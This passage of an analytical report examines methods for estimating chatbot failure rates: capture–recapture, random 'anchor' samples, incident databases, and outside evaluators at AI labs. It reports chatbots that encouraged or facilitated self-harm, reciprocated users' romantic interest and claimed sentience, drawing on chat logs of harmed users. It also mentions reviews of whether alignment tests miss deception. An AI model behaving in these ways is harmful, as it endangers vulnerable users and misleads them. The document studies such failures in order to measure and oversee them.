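Even with these differences, the Memory Book makes it very unlikely that the 4,400 names were close to a full count. It also helps decide between the two assumptions that fitted the lists equally well, one giving 9,700 deaths and the other 16,900. HRDAG evaluated the book and concluded that it missed at most a few tens of deaths. If so, the book's count of about 14,000 is a ceiling for the four months, because it covers a longer period and more kinds of victim. The 9,700 estimate is below that ceiling, and the 16,900 estimate is well above it, although its interval was wide enough to include lower values.

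HRDAG's analysts produced both the estimate and the evaluation, so this isn't an independent check. But the Memory Book lists people individually, and outsiders can dispute any entry.

### Hidden populations

Analysts also use overlapping lists to estimate the size of hidden living populations. Manrique-Vallier and colleagues mention estimates of the number of people in modern slavery in the UK, by Bales, Hesketh and Silverman in 2015, and in the Netherlands. A check like the Memory Book is hardly possible for these estimates. The population isn't closed, because people enter and leave slavery while the lists are growing, and many victims have strong reasons never to come forward.

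HRDAG argues that overlap estimation is trustworthy partly because researchers have used it so often for rare and stigmatised groups, including drug users with HIV in Bangkok. Frequent use is evidence of accuracy only if someone later counts the same group another way. Chatbot failures are more like these hidden populations than like war deaths, because they keep happening while the lists are growing and many of the people affected would rather keep them private.

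### What the better cases share

The analysts in Peru and Kosovo used names to match records. The Peruvian team used only records with a forename and both surnames. Two groups of staff matched these records separately and agreed on 94% of their decisions. Public reports of chatbot failures rarely identify the user, except in lawsuits and some reports of deaths.

The lists also covered a large part of the estimated deaths, about 36% in Peru as of 2003 and about 42% in Kosovo. At Srebrenica, according to HRDAG, the data sources overlapped almost perfectly, so analysts could use the simple two-list formula with little risk.

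High coverage limits the error when the assumptions fail. Suppose two lists each name 900 victims and share 810 of them. Assuming the lists are independent gives a total of 1,000, with each list covering 90% of the victims and ten victims on neither. If the odds ratio between the lists is really 5, 50 victims are on neither and the total is 1,040, which is 4% higher. Now suppose two lists each contain 10,000 chatbot failures and share 100 of them. Assuming independence gives a total of a million, but an odds ratio of 5 gives 4.9 million, almost five times as many.

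Public lists of chatbot failures are in the second situation. Even if every incident in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor involved the same chatbot in the same year, the two lists together would cover only about 0.3% of 4 million failures.

The lists in Peru also came mostly from organisations that gathered their own testimony, whereas incident databases mostly draw on the same news stories.

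Failures that end in a death come closest to meeting these conditions. Each death is a single event with a named victim, and courts, coroners and newspapers keep partly separate records. But Mengesha and colleagues found only four US self-harm cases from 2024 and 2025, whereas the smallest list in Peru, the Red Cross's, had 405 names.

Only the companies hold full chatbot logs, so outsiders have no equivalent of the Memory Book, but they could copy the test that the ministry's list made possible in Peru. In the earlier three-list example, the lists held 224 failures, and the estimated total was 564 under the simplest model and 1,224 under the fullest. A new, independent list of 50 failures should share about 20 with the old lists if the simplest model is right, and about nine if the fullest is. That difference is large enough to distinguish the models fairly reliably. The new list would have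 to come from a source the old ones don't reach, such as a regulator's complaints file, because another collection of news stories would overlap too much and favour the lower total.

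## What happened when AI incident records were pooled or checked

In 2026, four groups of researchers combined AI incident records with other evidence or compared them with a fuller count. They studied chatbots and self-harm, self-driving cars, software security and insurance. None of the four used the overlap between lists to estimate how many failures are missing from them, and none combined a chat corpus, an audit, a survey and incident reports into one failure rate. Other researchers may have tried either.

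### Self-harm cases in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues took their four US self-harm cases from the OECD's monitor. In the AI Incident Database, their language model found eight cases about individuals, two from 2024 and six from 2025. The researchers don't report how many cases the two collections share. If all four of the monitor's cases are among the database's eight, the two-list formula gives a total of eight. If only one is, it gives 32. Either total would estimate only how many cases are newsworthy.

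Raw counts of matching entries are a poor guide even to that. Entries in the monitor that matched the question rose from 8 to 77, while distinct cases rose from one to three. The other entries were duplicates or general stories about chatbots and suicide. The monitor can record one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart, so a long lawsuit may produce many entries.

The language model also estimated how many failures lay behind each entry in the AI Incident Database. Its estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries, one about harmful chatbot personas and the other about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Neither entry describes verified failures, so they don't belong in a worst-case lower bound. The researchers' main estimate also uses OpenAI's figures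 on suicidal users, so the database entry can't independently support it.

### From weekly users to failed conversations

The main estimate is 2.4 million failed conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. For each month, Mengesha and colleagues in effect calculated

failures = US weekly users × 0.15% × weeks in the month × share of undesired replies.

The researchers estimated the number of US chatbot users from ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. To include other chatbots, the researchers divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI sites, which fell from about 75% to about 60%. For January 2024 this gives 140 million × 0.18 / 0.75, or about 34 million US users. Their figure for December 2025 is 243 million.

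OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent then gives about 50,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. Mengesha and colleagues take the share of undesired replies from OpenAI's tests of three versions of its models. They read the results as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after an update.

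Drawing straight lines between the published user numbers and traffic shares reproduces the totals to within about 5%.

| Period | Average US weekly users | Conversations about suicide | Undesired share | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 54 million | 4.2 million | 60% | 2.5 million |
| January to July 2025 | 121 million | 5.5 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September 2025 | 187 million | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
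| October to December 2025 | 227 million | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |

On these figures, failures peaked at about 640,000 in July 2025 and fell by four-fifths to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. The researchers describe harm as increasing because the total for 2025 is higher than the total for 2024, but they acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

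### Weak points in the chain

The figure of 243 million users is suspiciously high. Elsewhere in the paper, Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey estimating that about 249 million US adults use the internet, so nearly all of them would have to use a chatbot every week for the figure to be right. The calculation probably counts many people twice. Among adults who had used chatbots for health information, 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Gemini, so at least 19% had used both.

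The 0.15% figure is probably too low for this question, because it covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the researchers asked about anyone who seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The calculation also counts only one conversation a week for each such user, which lowers the estimate further. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the combined error is.

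The undesired share is the weakest input. OpenAI deliberately tested hard conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations about suicide is probably lower, perhaps much lower. No test results exist for models older than GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is a guess. Applying the results to Gemini, Character.AI and every other chatbot is also a guess. The table uses the rebuilt figures to show how the estimate changes under other assumptions.

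| Assumption | Failures in 2024 | Failures in 2025 | Share of these conversations that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test results hold for every chatbot | 2.5 million | 4.2 million | 60%, then 34% |
| Other companies' chatbots didn't improve in 2025 | 2.5 million | 5.3 million | 60%, then 43% |
| Every model fails a tenth as often in ordinary use as in the tests | 0.25 million | 0.42 million | 6%, then 3.4% |
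| The tests overstate failures tenfold for GPT-4o, fivefold for the first GPT-5 and twofold for the update | 0.25 million | 0.61 million | 6%, then 4.9% |

Changing one input can move the total by a factor of ten. Only a handful of cases are recorded, and the estimate is several hundred thousand times higher. That gap doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because the databases rarely include bad replies that didn't lead to a death or lawsuit.

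### Whether the trend is safer than the total

Mengesha and colleagues trust the change between years more than either total. Their framework uses two trends, the number of people or conversations exposed to a possible harm and the amount of harm per exposure. If exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, they classify the harm as "Mitigating". If both rise, they classify it as "Escalating".

In this case exposure tripled, from about 4 million conversations to 12 million, while failures rose by a factor of about 1.7, so failures per conversation fell by a little under half. To allow for error, the researchers gave each harm estimate an uncertainty factor of 2, meaning its 95% range runs from half the estimate to twice the estimate, and each exposure estimate a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values for all four estimates and counted how often each trend went up or down.

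Failures per conversation fall in about 82% of such draws and rise in about 14%. The framework subtracts the second share from the first, divides the difference, about 68%, among its classes, and counts the remaining 32% or so as unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% Mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% Escalating.

The researchers describe the uncertainty factors as rough estimates. If the factor for harm were 4 instead of 2, Mitigating would get about 31% and unclassifiable about 57%. A factor of 2 seems too small unless nearly all of the error is the same in both years, because the undesired share alone could be wrong by a factor of ten.

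The researchers argue that stable biases cancel out of a trend. Many of the biases in this chain do cancel, but only because the researchers calculated failures by multiplying conversations by the undesired share. Dividing failures by conversations therefore gives back that share, which was 60% in 2024 and averaged 34% in 2025. The user numbers and market shares affect only how much weight each month gets. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is therefore OpenAI's own test result, extended to the whole industry.

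The result is real and the improvement is large, but the bias in the tests may not be stable. If OpenAI picked hard conversations partly because older models had failed on them, the tests would overstate the failures of older models more than those of newer ones. In the last row of the table, that kind of bias reduces the improvement from 44% to 18%. Mengesha and colleagues themselves point out another unstable bias. ChatGPT's share of users fell during the two years, so any error in applying its figures to other chatbots matters more in 2025.

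### Fraud complaints and a survey

The same paper uses a calculation much like the multiplier method to estimate the number of victims of investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI's internet crime centre received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 and about 62,000 in 2025 about a kind of cryptocurrency fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. According to research that the US Federal Trade Commission quotes, about 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Dividing the complaints by that share gives roughly 20 times as many victims, about 850,000 in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025.

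The register and the surveys don't match well. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, cover all mass-market consumer fraud, and count complaints to any government body, not only the FBI. If 2% of victims complain to the FBI, the total number of victims for 2025 would be 3.1 million. It would be lower if people who lose their savings are more likely to complain than other fraud victims. It is also unknown how many of the complaints involved a deepfake. Mengesha and colleagues give the victim numbers only as an illustration and leave the trend unclassified.

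The researchers have better data on self-driving cars because federal rules require companies to report certain crashes. They counted 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second, so the estimated rate fell from 9.4 to about 5.4 crashes per million miles. The framework gives Mitigating a weight of 91% here, mostly because the crash counts come from a regulator.

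### Press reports and California's collision records

Self-driving cars also provide a test of whether reporting bias is stable. California requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the press-based records in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

The database recorded at most four incidents a month, and the state recorded up to 22 collisions. If journalists covered a constant share of collisions, the two series should rise and fall together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper reports 85 months of data, although the period contains 74. The 95% interval is about −0.1 to 0.34 with either number. Because press coverage often lags, the researchers also shifted one series by up to six months in each direction.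 The highest correlation, at a shift of two months, was 0.199, which is still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Even if the press reported a constant share of collisions, the correlation would be below 1 because the press counts are so small. Suppose the state recorded an average of eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and each collision had a one-in-ten chance of entering the database. The expected correlation would then be about 0.5. The observed correlation is well below that, so random variation in small counts probably doesn't fully explain why it is so low.

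Some of the mismatch comes from differences in what the sources cover. The database includes incidents outside California and incidents with human-supervised Tesla cars. As far as their description shows, Abraham and colleagues didn't remove these before calculating the correlation, so its weakness could reflect changes in journalists' interest, a different mix of events or both. In either case, it isn't safe to assume that the database captures a constant share of California's collisions.

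The researchers also sorted every month in each series into one of six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion" or "Endemic Mitigated", depending on how high the count was and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would produce agreement in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

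Part of this low score is built into the comparison. The database had no incidents in 46 of the months, so the method labeled them "No Evidenced Occurrence". The state's records never received that label because they had at least one collision every month, so the two sources had to disagree in more than half of the months. The disagreement still shows that a month with no incidents in a press-based database is not necessarily a safe one.

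An algorithm that detects abrupt changes in a series found five in the collision reports and three in the press data, and only two coincided. The press data showed no change in early 2020, when the pandemic probably disrupted testing, or in August 2023, which the researchers link to the robotaxi company Cruise suspending operations.

This weakens the argument that a stable bias will cancel out of a trend, because the bias didn't look stable in a field where researchers could check it. Mengesha and colleagues compare whole years, while the test by Abraham and colleagues used months, which are noisier. Annual counts might track collisions better, but the period contains only six full years. Chatbot failures are probably harder to track than car crashes, because a crash leaves damage, and often witnesses, in a public street.

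Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts should read the incident reports and judge the phase, using what they know about the industry. They tried this themselves with press reports and identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the important changes, which they say fit the collision records. This shows that the reports contain useful detail that a count discards. But the researchers also had the collision records, so the test wasn't blind. A panel judging chatbots would have no such records to correct it.

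### A correction that multiplies counts a hundredfold

The OWASP project ranks the ten most important security risks in software built on language models, based largely on a vote of practitioners. Lambros and Wilson checked a version of this ranking against 6,639 incident records, 6,297 from databases of software vulnerabilities and 342 from AIAAIC, whose records of AI-related harm read like news stories. Three language models classified each record into one of 20 categories.

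The classifier made many mistakes, so the analysts corrected each category's count with a Bayesian model. Its basic logic is

true count = records in the category × precision / recall,

where precision is the share of records in a category that belong there, and recall is the classifier's sensitivity for that category. If 300 records are in a category, with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, the corrected count is 400. Precision ranged from 93% for prompt injection, in which hidden or hostile instructions take over a model, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that models use to look up text by meaning.

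These precision figures come from the security records. The analysts did not check precision in the harm records, so they used a flat prior, with a mean of 50%. They also had no direct measurement of recall in the harm records for 16 of the 20 categories, so they used a Beta(1, 101) prior for those, with a mean of about 1%.

Dividing a count by a recall of 1/102 multiplies it by 102, so ten harm records in one of these categories would become 10 × 0.5 × 102 = 510 estimated incidents. With a recall of 80%, they would become about six. If the same prior means applied to all 342 harm records, which make up only 5% of the corpus, the estimate would be about 17,000 incidents, nearly three times the number of security records.

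The prior for recall is also very wide. Its middle 95% runs from about 0.025% to 3.6%, which corresponds to multipliers from about 4,000 down to 28. Because the prior is densest near zero, the average multiplier is infinite, so the result must depend heavily on other parts of the model, such as its prior for the true rate.

Lambros and Wilson call the recall prior conservative and say that it widens their intervals. It does, but it also raises the counts, so it isn't conservative for estimating the number of incidents. They wanted only a ranking of categories, which wouldn't change if every count were multiplied by the same number. But this correction applies only to harm records in some categories, so it favours categories with many such records.

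The rankings from the incident data and the vote agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Misinformation, for example, ranked second in the incident data and thirteenth in the vote. Lambros and Wilson attribute this gap largely to the many news stories about deepfakes in AIAAIC and warn that they couldn't check precision there. If misinformation was one of the 16 categories, the recall prior may also have widened the gap.

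The analysts tested the ranking against 1,200 records that one of them had labelled by hand, and the order of the categories matched closely. But that analyst had overruled the language models' consensus on 553 of the 1,200, and nobody else labelled the records independently. Both analysts belong to the OWASP working group. They call the analysis exploratory, and the published list gives the incident data a quarter of the weight and the vote three-quarters.

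Even perfect measurements of precision and recall would not turn these counts into failure rates. In this model, recall is the chance that the classifier recognises a record already in the corpus, so it does not account for failures that never reached a database. The counts also have no denominator, because nobody knows how much people used the software.

### An incident index for insurers

Insurers would like a figure for AI comparable to deaths per mile driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to approximate one from public data for 2023 to 2025. They ask only whether incidents are growing more slowly than use. They don't claim to measure an absolute rate, because the datasets "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single rate".

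Their incident index averages four series, each divided by its 2023 value where the data go back that far. The series are generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's disclosures about content moderation, Anthropic's disclosures about banned accounts and child-abuse material, and lawsuits over generative AI. A usage index combines the user numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access, which has double weight.

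By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19.3 times, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%. The researchers recalculated the ratio without each series in turn and then without each possible pair, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index included only the two companies' disclosures and rose 146-fold, mainly because those series have little or no data for 2023.

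Trout and colleagues describe several biases in their data. The AI Incident Database records more incidents when AI gets more public attention and fewer as failures become too routine to make the news. They suspect the second effect is much larger. Company disclosures rise when a company spends more on detection, and they include attempts it blocked as well as harm that occurred. OpenAI's figures may count the same complaint several times. The researchers estimated one missing period of Anthropic's bans by projecting backwards. The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers and courts as well as on harm, and most of those counted are American. In the usage data, newer models process far more text for the same task, and Google's total includes AI features that run in ordinary searches.

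Recalculating the index without some of the series can show that one source drives the result, but it can't show a bias that most of them share. Recorded incidents divided by use equals the failure rate times the chance that a failure is recorded. If that ratio falls by 80%, AI systems may be failing a fifth as often as before, or they may be failing just as often, with each failure a fifth as likely to reach a journalist, a court or a database.

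A large fall in the chance that an incident is recorded is plausible, because the capacity to record incidents can't easily grow 19-fold in two years. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, and that most of these contributors submit articles they happen to read.

One comparison in the insurance study takes both numbers from the same company, which avoids the mismatch between sources. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the moderation figures fell by about 12% relative to messages. Trout and colleagues think that better detection may have hidden a larger improvement. Detection probably did improve, but without a measure of how much, the data aren't enough to tell whether ChatGPT became safer per message.

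## What one random sample of conversations would add

A random sample of conversations includes failures whether or not anyone reported them, so it could show whether AI systems are really failing less often. It would also give capture–recapture a source that is independent of all the others. If chance alone decides which conversations enter the sample, a failure's presence on another list can't affect whether it is selected.

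Robert Lyles and colleagues at Emory University developed this approach for disease surveillance and call the random sample an "anchor stream". They add it to an existing list, such as the positive results from a voluntary testing programme, and make no assumption about how cases got onto that list.

### The anchor estimator

Let ψ be the known probability that any given conversation enters the sample. The sample should then contain a share ψ of the failures that are missing from the list. Dividing the number it contains by ψ estimates how many are missing, and the failures on the list only need counting:

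total = failures on the list + failures found only in the sample / ψ.

Suppose public lists contain 300 of a chatbot's failures from one year, the random sample covers a share ψ = 0.1% of that year's conversations, and reviewers find 45 failures in the sample, none of them listed. The estimated total is 300 + 45 / 0.001 = 45,300 failures. The sample alone gives 45,000, so the lists add almost nothing. The ordinary two-list formula and Chapman's correction don't use the known value of ψ, so with no overlap between the lists and the sample, the first gives infinity and the second gives 301 × 46 / 1 − 1 = 13,845.

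A longer list reduces the variance more. If U of the N total failures are missing from the list, the variance of the anchor estimate is U(1 − ψ)/ψ, compared with N(1 − ψ)/ψ for the estimate from the sample alone. The ratio is U/N, so a list that holds 40% of all failures cuts the variance by 40%.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the list | 300 | 18,000 |
| Sampled failures that are on the list | 0 | 18 |
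| Sampled failures that are not | 45 | 27 |
| Anchor estimate | 45,300 | 45,000 |
| Standard error | 6,700 | 5,200 |
| Standard error from the sample alone | 6,700 | 6,700 |

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested the method on simulated epidemics in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. In one set of simulations, 500 of 10,000 people were infected. The list favoured people with symptoms and held about 38% of the cases, and the random sample covered a tenth of the population. Adding the list to the sample cut the variance of the estimate by about 37%. Chapman's formula gave a less precise estimate than the random sample alone.

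They also estimated how many of 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta had had a recurrence. Hospital reports, checked against medical records, identified 64 cases. A random sample of 200 patients contained 31 recurrences, 19 of which were not in the hospital reports. Combining the reports and the sample gave an estimate of 161.5 recurrences (130 to 204), so the reports had missed about three in five. The sample alone gave 159.5 (113 to 206).

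The example also shows how much the total depends on the reviewers' judgments. The random sample included 15 patients with a confirmed hospital report, and its reviewers decided that three of them had not had a recurrence. Doerfler and colleagues counted those three as non-cases but accepted the 52 reports about patients outside the sample. If a fifth of all the confirmed reports were wrong, as in the sample, the total would be about 152. Reviewers will probably disagree more about whether a chatbot failed to discourage self-harm than about whether a patient had a recurrence.

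*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the random sample to correct errors in the list. Suppose a list holds 30,000 complaints, 30 of the conversations complained about are in the sample, and reviewers confirm 18 of those 30 as failures. Then about 60% of the complaints, or 18,000, are about real failures. If the sample also contains 27 failures that nobody complained about, and ψ, the share of conversations sampled, is 0.1%, those 27 represent about 27,000 failures. The estimated total is 18,000 + 27,000 = 45,000.

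Analysts can merge several lists into one before this calculation, even if the lists depend strongly on each other, because the merged list only has to be independent of the random sample.

The method still requires reviewers to match sampled failures to the lists. If they failed to recognise the 18 listed failures in the long-list example, the estimate would rise from 45,000 to 63,000. Using the sample alone requires no matching, so outsiders with short public lists would do better to leave the lists out.

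*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the sample after voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected doesn't affect whether someone volunteers for testing. If researchers contacted sampled chatbot users while a complaints file was still open, the contact might prompt some of them to complain, and the file would no longer be independent of the sample.

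### Sampling rare failures

A sampling probability of 0.1% would select at least 62 million ChatGPT conversations a year. People can't read that many, and a classifier would raise too many false alarms if the failure were rare. The failure rate doesn't depend on the sampling probability, so a smaller sample would be enough for a common failure. For a rare one, the usual solution is to divide the conversations into groups and sample some groups more heavily. Doerfler and colleagues note that the anchor estimator allows this.

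Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations in a month, and a detector flags a million of them as possible failures. Reviewers read 5,000 flagged conversations chosen at random and find 400 failures, which implies about 80,000 among all those flagged (72,000 to 88,000). They also read 5,000 unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the 3/n rule, up to 0.06% of the unflagged conversations, or about 600,000, could still be failures.

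This design gives a good lower bound of about 72,000 failures but a poor upper bound of about 680,000. To bound the number of unseen failures at 20,000, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 unflagged conversations without finding a failure. A company that publishes only the failures its detector caught and its reviewers confirmed is therefore publishing a lower bound on the total.

### Calibrating the other sources

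A random sample can also be used to estimate the bias of the other sources, which an evidence synthesis otherwise has to take from assessors. In the earlier example, a public corpus had 40 failures in 100,000 conversations and a set of donated histories had 24 in 12,000. With the assessors' priors, the combined estimate was 0.08% (0.03% to 0.22%). If a random sample of 50,000 conversations from the same period contained 30 failures, a rate of 0.06%, adding it to the model would change the estimate to 0.062% (0.044% to 0.087%). The sample alone gives an almost equally narrow interval, so the biased sources add little for that period.

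The outside sources become more useful in the next period, when there may be no new random sample. Comparing them with the current sample shows that the corpus recorded about two-thirds of the true rate and the donated histories more than three times it. If the corpus later contains 20 failures in 100,000 conversations and its bias hasn't changed, the true rate is about 0.03% (0.016% to 0.057%). With only the assessors' prior for the bias, the interval would be 0.008% to 0.14%.

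An anchor also reveals a bias that all the other sources share. If every public source missed nine in ten failures in conversations about suicide, each would give a failure rate one-tenth of the anchor's.

How long the calibration lasts depends on how fast the biases change. If they typically change by a factor of 1.5 from one period to the next, the 95% interval in the example extends a factor of 2.8 either side of the estimate after one period, compared with 1.9 if they don't change. By the third period, the old measurement is a worse guide to the bias than the assessors' original range.

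Chatbots can change faster than that. Based on the figures Mengesha and colleagues took from OpenAI's tests, a corpus that ended in July 2025 would have overstated the share of undesired replies about self-harm threefold in August and more than sevenfold in October, even with a perfect anchor measurement of its July bias. A corpus that was still being collected would reflect the improvement, but its calibration could still fail if an update helped the users in the corpus more than other users. It seems sensible to draw a new anchor after every major model update and to treat an older one as evidence about the earlier model.

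If 300 of 45,000 failures reached the public lists, one in 150 was reported, but the comparison with California's collision records suggests that this share wouldn't stay constant either.

### Panels of users who donate their logs

Outsiders could try to collect a random sample of conversations without a company's help. They would select people at random from the population, ask the chatbot users among them to download their histories, and pay them for the files. The study by Karnam and colleagues showed that users will share their histories for money, but it recruited heavy users, so its sample wasn't random.

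Consent is the main weakness, because the researchers know the probability of inviting someone but not the probability that the person agrees, so ψ is no longer known. Suppose 20% of those invited donate, and 1% of the donors had a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm. If affected people are half as likely as others to donate, the true share is about 2%. With no assumption about the people who refused, the true share could be anywhere from 0.2% to 80.2%. To learn about those who refuse, researchers could offer randomly chosen people a larger payment. If the extra donors have had more failures than the others, those who still refuse probably have too.

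A panel also samples people instead of conversations, and one person's conversations resemble each other. If 1,000 donors each supply 200 conversations, and failures in the same person's conversations have a correlation of 0.05, the variance of the estimated failure rate is about 11 times (1 + 199 × 0.05) that of a simple random sample of the same size. The 200,000 conversations then give an estimate about as precise as 18,000 random ones would. Donors may also have deleted the conversations that matter most.

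### The logs of nineteen people who reported harm

Detailed chat logs can't provide a failure rate without random selection. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use they or their families considered psychologically harmful. The participants came from a public call for volunteers, a support group and referrals by journalists. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample contains no information about how many users don't have the problem.

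The logs can show how such conversations develop. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. After a message of romantic interest from either side, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. The researchers don't claim that these messages caused the longer conversations, since people who are more attached may both write such messages and stay longer.

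The study also includes percentages that readers could mistake for failure rates. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in response to 56% of them, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in response to about 10%. Similarly, 9% of replies broke OpenAI's standard in its hardest tests of GPT-5, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Moore and colleagues chose conversations whose users had come to harm, and most of those conversations were with the older GPT-4o.

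Even the count of 69 is a minimum. A language model flagged 81 messages and two researchers confirmed 69 of them, but they didn't read all the unflagged messages for cases the model had missed.

The logs still help with designing an anchor sample, because reviewers can learn from them what to look for and where. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number of very long conversations must contain most of the messages. Reviewers who read only the opening of each sampled conversation would miss much of what Moore and colleagues describe.

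Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and health authorities. This would help researchers study causes, but it would produce another list of cases, selected by the company's own detectors. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need a random sample of conversations that nobody had flagged.

### Companies' figures and companies' samples

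The easiest anchor to obtain is a sample that a company draws from its own logs. But published figures such as OpenAI's 0.15% of weekly users don't measure failures, and outsiders can't check the classifier behind them. Moore and colleagues, who used a similar tool, recommend "healthy uncertainty" about proportions that language models calculate from chat logs.

Anthropic has gone further by letting outsiders choose what to study. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, research groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation nonprofit METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 in a pilot. Stanford and Oxford looked at the Claude chatbot, and METR at the coding tool Claude Code. The researchers never received raw transcripts, and the samples covered only consumer plans.

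If Anthropic drew the Stanford or Oxford conversations at random, that set could anchor the estimate for consumer use of Claude. A failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations should appear about 25 times in it, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about 1.5. But outside reviewers couldn't check which conversations were failures without the transcripts, and business use would need separate bounds.

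### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to placing outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But an anchor sample would consist of customer data, which remains off limits according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

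OpenAI named four AI evaluation and research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, as its first assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering access to model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism but welcomes the choice of assessors.

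For estimating failure rates, what the assessments examine matters more than how much access the assessors have. OpenAI says the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", which excludes the public's conversations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. The review could show whether those tests miss deception or manipulation, but not how often ChatGPT's users encounter either.

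An evaluator could help create an anchor without reading customers' conversations. It could define failure in advance, generate the random numbers that select the conversations, and test the company's reviewers on invented transcripts whose correct grades it knows. The company's staff would read the real conversations. Outsiders would still have to trust the company to grade those as carefully as the test ones, but they would no longer have to trust its choice of conversations.

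### What regulators can ask for

Existing legal duties mostly produce lists of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but that nobody has to combine or publish the reports. California's law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a few developers and only very severe events.

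Reporting can be nearly complete in the right conditions. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and US commercial aircraft get reported. A list that complete would cut the variance of an anchor estimate by 91%. But a bad reply to a lonely user doesn't leave visible damage for staff to find, as a bird strike often does.

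The AI Act also lets the European Commission request information from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. These powers exist mainly to check compliance with the Act, so a provider could argue that they don't extend to a random sample of users' conversations. Privacy law would also limit what the provider could hand over. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines, but this right covers a chatbot only if the Commission has designated the chatbot as one of these.

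A regulator could more easily defend asking for counts than asking for transcripts. Mengesha and colleagues note that the AI Act and its code of practice already require providers to monitor their systems after release but don't specify how to analyse the data. The regulator could ask how many conversations took place in a given month, how many were drawn at random for review, and how many of those the reviewers judged to be failures under a published definition. Someone outside the company would still need to check how the sample was drawn and regrade some of the conversations.
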